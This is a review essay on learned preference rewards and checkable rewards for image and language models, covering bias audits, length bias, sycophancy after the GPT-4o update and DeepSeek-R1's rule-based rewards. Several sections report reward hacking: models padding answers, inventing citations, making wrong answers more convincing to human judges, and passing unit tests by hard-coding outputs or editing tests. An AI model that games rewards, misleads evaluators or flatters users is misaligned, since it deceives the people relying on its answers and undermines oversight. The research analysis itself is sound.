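When people disagree about two images, the loss discards how strongly each person felt. Suppose four people compare the same two pictures of foxes, and three pick the first. The average loss is smallest when $\sigma$ of the gap between the two scores equals 0.75, which puts the gap at $\log 3$, or about 1.1. We would get the same gap if three of them loved the first picture and the fourth couldn't stand it, or if all four found the pictures nearly equal and happened to split that way.

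Xu and colleagues had annotators rank between 4 and 9 images per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, showed people two images at a time and allowed ties. For a tie, their loss sets the target at 50–50, so the loss is zero when the two images' scores are equal and 0.12 when they differ by 1.

### Who chose, and what they were asked

The best-known preference rewards for images use roughly this loss and differ mostly in their data. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced the third of them, HPSv2.

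| | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Trained annotators from a data-labelling company | Users of a web app, judging images for their own prompts | Annotators judging images for other people's prompts |
| Generators | Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, versions of Stable Diffusion XL | Ten different models |
| Task | Rate each image for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank them | Pick the image they personally prefer, or call a tie | Rank images by aesthetic appeal, match to the prompt and quality |
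| Amount of data | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts | 583,747 examples from 4,375 users | 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs |
| Starting network | BLIP, a vision-language model | CLIP | CLIP |

Kirstain and colleagues argued for using real users' judgements because only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they had in mind. Their results support this. When the researchers' friends and colleagues tried to predict the users' choices, they scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guesses (above half because of how ties count). PickScore scored 70.5%. Kirstain and colleagues called this superhuman, but noted that the human judges had no access to the users' intentions, so the result reflects the difficulty of judging on someone else's behalf as much as PickScore's ability.

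The drawback is that nobody told the users what to value. They had come from Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit to play with an image generator, and may well have chosen a striking picture even if it left out part of the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favoured a more attractive image than plain CLIP did, sometimes one that followed the prompt less closely.

To train ImageReward, Xu and colleagues gave annotators written criteria, including guidance on what to do when one image was more faithful to the prompt and another was better made, and inspectors checked the results. This makes the judgements more consistent, but it also means that ImageReward partly learned the preferences of the people who wrote the criteria.

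*Human Preference Score v2* gathered prompts and images from a wide range of sources to try to remove bias. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) add in *Bias at the End of the Score* that a language model rewrote the prompts, and that the instructions to annotators put image quality ahead of match to the prompt. Under those instructions, a beautiful picture that misses part of its prompt can beat a plain, faithful one. This may partly explain why training on HPSv2 made images so colourful in 2023.

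These scorers are all meant to predict human preference, but a scorer can be less accurate on a dataset other than its own. ImageReward matched 65.1% of the choices in its own test set and scored 61.1% on Pick-a-Pic, where random guessing gets 56.8%.

A later scorer in the same series, from *HPSv3* (2025), did better across datasets. Its accuracy was 72.8% on PickScore's test set, 85.4% on HPSv2's and 76.9% on its own new one, where it beat HPSv2 by 19.3% and PickScore by 17.2%. It was trained on real photographs as well as generated images, while most of its predecessors were trained only on generated ones. This should matter more as generators improve, because a scorer trained only on the output of models from 2022 and 2023 has to extrapolate when a newer model makes a better image than any of them could. *HPSv3* reports a similar problem with PickScore, which separated weak generators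 well but was worse at separating mid-ranked ones.

### Beauty alone or preference in general

Developers disagree about whether to reward beauty alone or people's overall preference. The argument for beauty alone is that the score's meaning is relatively clear. For example, if the prompt is for a red cube on a blue ball, one image might be plain but correct and another lovely but with the colours swapped. An aesthetic reward may well be higher for the lovely image, and a developer who knows this can check the colours separately. A preference reward might be higher for either image, because it combines beauty and faithfulness to the prompt in proportions that nobody chose explicitly and that depend on the raters and their instructions.

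Beauty alone, however, predicts people's choices badly. On Pick-a-Pic, the LAION aesthetic predictor scored 56.8%, the same as random guessing. It did slightly better at predicting the choices of Xu and colleagues' annotators, scoring about 57% where guessing would get 50%. Kirstain and colleagues also generated many images for each prompt and used different scorers to select the best. Human raters preferred PickScore's selection to the aesthetic predictor's 85% of the time, but to an unselected image only 71% of the time, which suggests that selecting by aesthetic score was worse than not selecting at all. Some of the candidates came from prompts with added phrases such as "breathtaking" and "award-winning", which may have given the aesthetic predictor many attractive images that matched the original prompt less well.

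*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) distinguishes aesthetic preference from general preference, but tries to learn aesthetic preference from general preference data. Its method, SPO, generates a pool of candidates at each denoising step, uses a scorer to pick the best and worst, and trains the generator to favour the best. Related methods instead take a person's verdict on two finished images and apply it to every denoising step that led to them.

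Comparing candidates from the same late denoising step should help isolate beauty, because the early steps largely settle a picture's layout and the candidates should therefore differ mainly in finish. Two completed images may also differ in subject and composition, and a preference between them could be about any of these.

The scorer for SPO has to judge noisy images, which people never rated. The researchers started from PickScore, added the same amount of noise to both images in each human-labelled pair, and assumed that the preference stayed the same. This assumption seems reasonable for light noise but doubtful for heavy noise, where both images are close to static. Because the scorer starts from PickScore, its aesthetic standard is still the taste of people who choose between generated images, applied to smaller differences.

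The LAION predictor's poor accuracy shows that beauty is a bad substitute for overall preference. But a developer who measures faithfulness separately may not want a general score, because it would count faithfulness twice.

### Whose taste the scorers carry

A more basic objection to both kinds of score is that if a scorer learns from a particular group's judgements, using it to train a generator spreads that group's taste to everyone who uses the generator. Several audits have tested whether the scorers favour particular styles or people.

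Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, a threshold researchers often use for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 26 watercolours. None came from the museum's African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian collections. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the predictor reproduces a western view of art.

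The museum data are ambiguous on this point. Greek and Roman art has the lowest median score of any department, 4.29. European sculpture and decorative arts have a median of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of objects, wherever the objects come from, and some departments hold little else. Taylor and colleagues also mention this explanation. Whatever the cause, selecting training images with the predictor would leave very little African or Islamic art.

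Their evidence on style is stronger, because it compares paintings with paintings. They scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly western art. Cityscapes had a median of 5.97 and abstract paintings 4.94, and not one of 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. The predictor put 208 of 214 street scenes by Édouard Cortès at 6.5 or above, but only 1 of 762 works by Picasso. (Drawings did badly as well, with two among the museum's top 177, which is another reason to blame the line drawings in DDPO's aesthetic experiment on a faulty scorer.)

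For preference rewards, the most detailed evidence concerns faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Between the two real photographs, people tended to rank higher the face they also rated as more attractive. This was true of people ranking by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006) and of those ranking by image quality (p = 0.0018). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced the ratings.

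Mannering and colleagues then tested the scorers on 16,000 images. They made these by using an editing model on 100 face photographs to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, such as blond hair, a pointy nose or attractiveness, one at a time. For each attribute, they measured how closely the score followed the strength of the edit.

| Scorer | Correlation with the attractiveness edit | Rank among the 40 attributes |
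|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

An edit for attractiveness may also smooth the skin or improve the lighting, so these correlations probably overstate the effect. On unedited photographs, HPSv3's score still correlated at 0.35 with people's ratings of attractiveness. Attractiveness was not among the five attributes that correlated most strongly with the LAION predictor's score. Mannering and colleagues used this predictor as a control because it did not learn from preference choices, but it did learn from people's ratings. A score can therefore be learned from human judgements without strongly favouring attractive faces.

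Abdel Magid and colleagues studied sets of images that show similar people in similar settings and differ mainly in race and gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". Scores for occupations followed the American labour market, with images of men scoring higher for jobs held mostly by men. The images in a set also differed in small ways, such as earrings or background, but these differences are unlikely to explain a pattern that recurred across datasets.

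Among the preference rewards, ImageReward had the weakest bias towards attractive faces but one of the strongest towards White faces. Careful instructions to annotators may have reduced the bias towards attractiveness, but they did not prevent the racial bias.

### From the scorer to the images

A biased scorer need not produce an equally biased generator. The generator may rarely make the images on which the bias shows, or other parts of the score may outweigh the bias. Two of the audits first examined this without training, using a method called ReNO, which keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts the starting noise of one image step by step to raise the score. The resulting changes in the image show what the score rewards.

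Abdel Magid and colleagues started with noise that produced images of non-White people from prompts that didn't mention race, such as a prompt for a doctor. After they optimised the images for HPS, a classifier labelled 89% of these people as White, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for plain CLIP. In another test, with prompts that named the person's race and gender, optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a filter flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

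Mannering and colleagues used the same method with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". One generator, PixArt-α, followed the prompt well at first, and its faces averaged 0.15 for predicted attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimisation for HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input, but it still rewarded attractive faces over the unattractive ones requested.

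They also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. In both, predicted attractiveness trended upwards over three rounds of training, and the faces became younger and more often female. The training also removed visible flaws, so part of the increase in predicted attractiveness is an improvement most users would want.

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender bias from raters' choices to a trained video generator. When annotators for HPSv2's dataset chose between an image of a man and one of a woman, they favoured the man for 18 of 26 activities. In PickScore's dataset, users favoured the woman for 11 of 18, which is close to even. Cai and colleagues then scored matched images of men and women, trained copies of the same video generator on different scorers, and counted the men and women in the resulting videos.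 The prompts specified an activity and an ethnicity but no gender.

| Reward | Lean in the scorer, in standard deviations | Share of men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 towards men | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 towards women | 61% |
| PickScore | 0.12 towards women | 69% |
| Scorer trained to favour men | 1.53 towards men | 98% |
| Scorer trained to favour women | 0.74 towards women | 65% |

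The last two rows are the best evidence that the scorer causes the change. For these, Cai and colleagues built two datasets from the same 2.94 million pairs of images and labelled the man as the winner in one and the woman in the other. Reversing the labels lowered the share of men in the videos from 98% to 65%.

In every row the generator moved in the direction of the scorer's bias, but a larger bias did not always produce a larger change. HPSv2.1 favours women only slightly, yet it moved the generator further than the scorer that Cai and colleagues had deliberately built to favour women. Something else about HPSv2.1 must have contributed. Perhaps it gives higher scores to styles or settings in which the generator tends to draw women. An audit that finds only a small bias in a scorer is therefore weak evidence that training on it will change the generator only slightly.

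Cai and colleagues' results for ethnicity are harder to use. Under their formula, one of the printed values would mean that Middle Eastern people made up a negative share of the videos.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of learned scores can accept most of these findings and reply that the fault is in the data, which developers can change. The easiest thing to change is the wording of the question put to annotators. In Mannering and colleagues' study, people who ranked faces by image quality showed less bias towards attractive ones than people who ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028), although the bias did not disappear. ImageReward fits this pattern, since its annotators rated fidelity and match to the prompt before ranking images. But it also differs from the other scorers in its starting network and its annotators, so the instructions may not be the reason.

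Developers can also choose the data to counteract a known bias, as Cai and colleagues did. They argued that a neutral scorer would have left their generator's strong bias towards men in place, and that reducing it took a scorer with the opposite bias. This works only for a bias that someone has already measured, and the scorer has to suit the generator, because the same scorer would make a balanced generator biased.

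A third option is to correct the score afterwards. Mannering and colleagues predicted the attractiveness $A$ of each face and replaced the score $S$ with

$$\hat{S} = S + aA + b,$$

choosing $a$ and $b$ to make the new score reveal as little as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the old one. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The predictor of attractiveness learned from people's ratings too, however, so the correction brings in the taste of another group of raters.

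Other researchers have questioned the use of a single score. A multi-dimensional scorer learns to rate several aspects of an image separately, so a developer can see which ones the image does well on. MPS is a scorer of this type, but its scores still followed attractiveness more closely than any other attribute. If raters let an attractive face influence their judgement of quality, asking about quality separately won't remove that influence.

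Personalised scores address the problem of the overruled minority more directly. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these records to fit a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most choices. It sets aside 50 pairs per user to test whether the reward predicts that person's later decisions. In the example of the foxes, the fourth person would get their own score instead of one vote in four. But most people have no such history when they first use a generator, and a developer who trains one set of weights for everybody still has to decide how to combine the scores.

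## The case for human preference in language models

People can usually tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write a good one themselves. Liu and colleagues give this as a main reason for training language models on preferences. They add that qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity rarely have one correct answer for a model to copy. Before preference rewards became common, the usual reward for text was a formula that compared the model's output with something a person had written.

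### Learned preference against ROUGE

For summaries, the standard formula was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written reference. The simplest version is the fraction of the reference's words that also appear in the summary. Suppose the reference is "teacher does not believe the dog ate my homework". The summary "teacher does believe the dog ate my homework" contains eight of the nine words and scores 89%, though it reverses the meaning. "My hungry dog excuse failed to convince her" is accurate but shares only two words, so it scores 22%. Other versions count pairs of words or the longest sequence that both texts contain in the same order, and they have much the same weakness.

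*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with a learned preference reward, using Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned from their choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. The full dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

The researchers compared the two rewards using best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N summaries of a post and the one with the highest reward is selected. No weights change, so the result doesn't depend on the details of a training algorithm. ROUGE compared each candidate with the post author's own summary, while the reward model scored candidates without it. Even so, as N increased, the human-judged quality of the selected summaries peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the reward model, and at a substantially lower level.

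ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained only to imitate human-written ones, and about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on summaries from a model trained on preferences. The reward model still agreed with the labellers 62% of the time on summaries from the preference-trained model.

Stiennon and colleagues then used the reward model for reinforcement learning, with PPO and a KL penalty. In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the Reddit authors. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the authors, the figure was 43%. This result compares preference training with imitation, so the evidence against ROUGE itself comes from the best-of-N experiment.

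These results are no longer recent, but they remain the clearest case for using a learned preference as the reward instead of a simple formula. They also depended on careful work with the labellers. In a similar earlier project, the labellers liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor, and the model learned to copy long passages from the source. Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

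Even with this care, the reward model overvalued length. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edit 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model in this test scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The trained models wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the largest model's advantage over imitation. After the researchers controlled for length, people still preferred its summaries to the authors' about 65% of the time.

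### Longer answers

Liu and colleagues' example of preference data shows how easily length can be confused with quality. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, says that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer, which is more accurate, more cautious and much longer. The choice alone doesn't show which of these differences mattered, so a reward model has to learn that from many other pairs.

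Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of preference training came from answer length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on a technical forum, and RLCD contains synthetic preferences made by prompting a model to write a good answer and a bad one.

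| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between learned reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
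| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If training improves answers in ways unrelated to length, rewards should rise within the groups. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward came from rises within groups, and the rest came from answers moving into longer groups. The 2% figure is a little uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

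The last row of the table comes from a reward that ignored the content of the answer. With $L$ as a target length, it was

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The length reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may also have been biased toward longer answers, but they didn't always pick the longer one. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers with more description.

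Singhal and colleagues' findings suggest why a 56% preference for longer answers led to a correlation as high as 0.72. The reward models learned little from most pairs. The few pairs they predicted confidently tended to be ones where the longer answer had won, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer had won.

Reinforcement learning can then amplify the bias, because a small $\beta$ magnifies even mild preferences. Singhal and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04. If a reward model had learned only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time, the optimal policy would have about 300 times the base model's odds of giving the longer answer, though real training stops well short of that optimum.

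A defender of preference rewards can reply that longer answers often contain more information, and that much of the fault lies in how reward models learn from the data. Experiments by Singhal and colleagues partly support this reply. When they balanced the Stack data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and beat those of the model trained on unbalanced data 57% of the time. But balancing failed on the other two datasets. The WebGPT reward model became barely more accurate than guessing, and on RLCD the correlation with length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

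Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions. For each question they prepared an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model with no length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not it is padded. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, favoured the shorter answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

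Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of error without retraining the reward models. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers $h$ before computing the score. They averaged these lists over long correct answers, subtracted the average over short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that roughly represents verbosity, and they removed it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

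The reward model then scores $h_{\text{new}}$, which has no component in that direction. The gap between padded and unpadded answers shrank, and accuracy on the unpadded ones stayed about the same.

Other recent evidence also suggests that length matters less than it did in 2023. *PIKA* (2025) looked at 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The answer with the highest reward was the longest in 30.8% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. The correlation between reward and length was 0.31. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says models most commonly exploit writing style, particularly length. It reports the same bias in reward models that score each step of a model's reasoning.

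Correcting for length may also leave other shortcuts open. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one bias can redirect training towards another. If a developer penalises long answers, for example, the model might learn to use confident language or neat formatting instead. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for more specific cues, such as features that make an answer seem professional without improving it. It then adds one of these cues to the losing answer in a pair, leaves the winner unchanged, and trains the reward model to still prefer the winner, which should teach it to ignore the cue.

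### Wrong answers that convince people

A well-argued mistake is harder to detect than a long answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of an answer with invented references, which looks the same as a properly sourced one until someone looks the references up. The usual process for collecting preferences doesn't include that check. If raters reward the appearance of good sourcing, a model can increase its reward by inventing sources.

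*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing. In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs. People then judged whether the output was correct, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

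| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | People's judgements of answers and arguments, with no time limit | Choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models | Two simple unit tests |
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

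Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The figures in the last row come only from problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so they measure how convincing each version's mistakes were. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that still passed the tests people tried.

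The reply about hurried raters is somewhat persuasive here, because three minutes is very little time to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem. In the programming experiment, the reward was two simple unit tests, chosen because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own, so that result isn't direct evidence about preferences.

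But haste can't explain everything. The task-specific reward for questions came from people who had no time limit, and approval of wrong answers rose just as much as it did with the general reward. Perhaps the unhurried raters also made mistakes, or perhaps the reward model failed to learn what they knew. The experiment doesn't show which, or how many of the trained model's errors an unhurried evaluator would have caught.

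A more serious dispute is whether the results are right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. They corrected the bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute whether these experiments demonstrated it under ordinary training. Since they corrected only one experiment, the others remain in doubt, and it would be unwise to use the figures in the table to estimate how large the effect usually is.

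Fein and colleagues more recently found a related weakness by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and leaving others direct. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they included the phrase. When only the correct answer included it, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such a reward would encourage a model to sound certain whether or not it was right. Removing a single direction again helped, and the reward models then tended to favour doubt on the questions they got wrong and directness on the ones they got right. The experiment tested only the scores, so it doesn't show how many people a model trained on them would mislead.

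### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

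OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals OpenAI uses to shape its models, but does not describe a new reward.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the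 main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI said the thumbs ratings had likely amplified the problem, but did not claim that they alone caused it. The company published no weights for the different rewards and no experiment in which it removed only the new one, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

A small change in the reward weights can matter a lot when two kinds of answer have similar scores. Suppose, hypothetically, that the main reward gives a candid answer 0.50 and a flattering one 0.48, and that the thumbs signal adds 0.03 to the flattering answer. A model that only maximises reward would switch from always giving the candid answer to always giving the flattering one. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a base model that gives the two answers equally often, the share of candid answers would fall only from 55% to 48%.

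*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version of this result. When several answers are nearly tied for the highest reward, a tiny change in the reward can abruptly change the best policy. Adding a bonus for randomness makes the change gradual, but the resulting policy earns less reward. Xu mentions the sudden shift towards sycophancy as an example of the instability the theory is meant to explain. This explanation is plausible, but without OpenAI's scores nobody can check whether the answers were nearly tied.

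OpenAI's tests before the release failed to stop the update. None of them tested specifically for sycophancy. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI says these trials rely on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings were therefore part of both the reward and the check on the result, so the check could easily share the reward's bias. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

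Defenders of preference rewards can fairly blame this failure on one badly weighted signal, the thumbs-up. Unlike someone carefully comparing answers, a user who gives a thumbs-up rates a single answer in their own conversation, often about something personal, without seeing a more candid alternative. OpenAI also said its main reward had kept flattery under control. But it didn't explain how much of that reward came from human preferences, so the episode can't show that better preference data would have been enough to prevent the problem.

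Older evidence also suggests that ordinary comparisons reward flattery. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading assistants and showed that preference data measurably tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that most of the evidence on how training increases sycophancy is observational and often leaves open whether the cause is the learned reward, the training algorithm or both.

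*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. When a rater says only which answer is better, the choice doesn't record whether that answer won because it was right or because it was agreeable. If raters tend to see agreement as a sign of quality, more choices from them will only confirm the pattern. This is a good argument against collecting more of the same data, but a weaker one against collecting data from better-informed raters, since someone who knows the right answer has less reason to rely on agreement.

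Sycophancy persists in current reward models. Fein and colleagues found it in the same five models they tested for length, but their method of removing a direction was much less effective against it than against length bias. They suggest that agreement is hard to separate from other features of an answer, including some that make it good. People often agree with a user because the user is right, so a reward model that ignored agreement entirely would lose useful information.

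Other corrections look more promising. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a limit during training that stops the model from agreeing with users' stated views more often than it did before that training. Among the models that meet this limit, the method selects the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model ordinary preference training would produce. The method doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had.

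*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) corrects the reward model instead, and tests it on answers that are flattering but wrong. A standard reward model was vulnerable to these answers, especially when the data contained a lot of flattery, and the correction made it more accurate. Building such a test requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is easy for arithmetic but much harder for advice about whether to leave a job.

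## The case for rewards a program can check

When the right answer to a question is already known, a program can check the model's answer against it without a model of people's preferences. The main argument for such rewards, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that a deterministic check has no reward-model error, so the generator has no flawed model of people's preferences to exploit. The remaining failure is an output that passes the check without being correct.

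*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a more modest standard, under which the check can make mistakes as long as it is reliable enough that raising the reward also improves performance on the real task.

### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding learned rewards

The best-known use of checkable rewards comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to reason using GRPO and two equally weighted rule-based rewards. The accuracy reward checked the final answer to a maths problem or ran the model's code against test cases. The format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags, and neither reward assessed the reasoning itself.

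Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". They added that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates training.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, which makes more than five million answers. Very little kept the model near its base, because the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001 and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Training at this scale with so weak a penalty would strongly favour any answers that a learned reward had overrated, a problem that an accurate answer check doesn't create.

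R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although no reward was given for length or checking.

### Answer matching and unit tests

For answer matching, developers usually ask the model to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box. A program extracts the answer and compares it with a stored one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this simple but brittle, because a model can solve the problem but write the answer in a different form. If the stored answer is 1/2, a program that compares characters will reject 0.5. Many systems therefore also use symbolic simplification, which can show that the two are equal.

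Answer matching can also reward right answers reached by luck. A model that makes two mistakes that cancel out, or guesses correctly, gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly.

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected output. Because the tests cover only a few of the possible inputs, a program can pass them without solving the task. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the tests are 2, 3, 4 and 9. A function that answers "prime" only for numbers below 4 passes all four tests but is wrong about 5. A program can also store the expected outputs and return them when the test inputs appear. If the model can edit the project's files, it may be able to change the tests.

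Wen and colleagues' disputed programming experiment may have been open to such shortcuts, since its reward was only two simple tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checks, explains why a flaw may affect one model and not another. Training can only reinforce a shortcut that the model sometimes produces, so a model too weak to find the flaw can't exploit it. In one of the reviewed studies, Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Tests that worked well for one model may therefore be inadequate for a more capable one.

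### Scoring a picture with an object detector

For images, the usual check is GenEval, which Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) built to measure how accurately generators follow prompts about objects. The prompt "two red cups left of a dog" combines more requirements than any single GenEval prompt, but the same tools can check each part.

1. An object detector called Mask2Former looks for 80 kinds of everyday object. For each one it finds, it returns a box, an outline and a confidence score.
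2. The program counts the cups and dogs. It normally keeps detections with confidence above 0.3, but raises the threshold to 0.9 for counting, because the detector tends to return too many doubtful boxes when an image contains several objects of one kind.
3. For colour, the program crops the image to each cup and replaces the background with grey. CLIP then compares the crop with phrases such as "a photo of a red cup" and "a photo of a blue cup", and the closest match gives the colour.
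4. For position, the program compares the centres of the boxes. A cup counts as left of the dog only if the centres are far enough apart, relative to the size of the boxes.

In GenEval itself, an image passes only if every part is correct. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, turned this test into a training reward that gives partial credit. For counting, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

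where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects in the prompt and $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number the detector finds. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, an image with four scores 1, and an image with three or five scores 0.75. This avoids the problem with the strawberries in Clark and colleagues' experiment, where every extra detection raised the reward. For colour and position, an image gets part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right.

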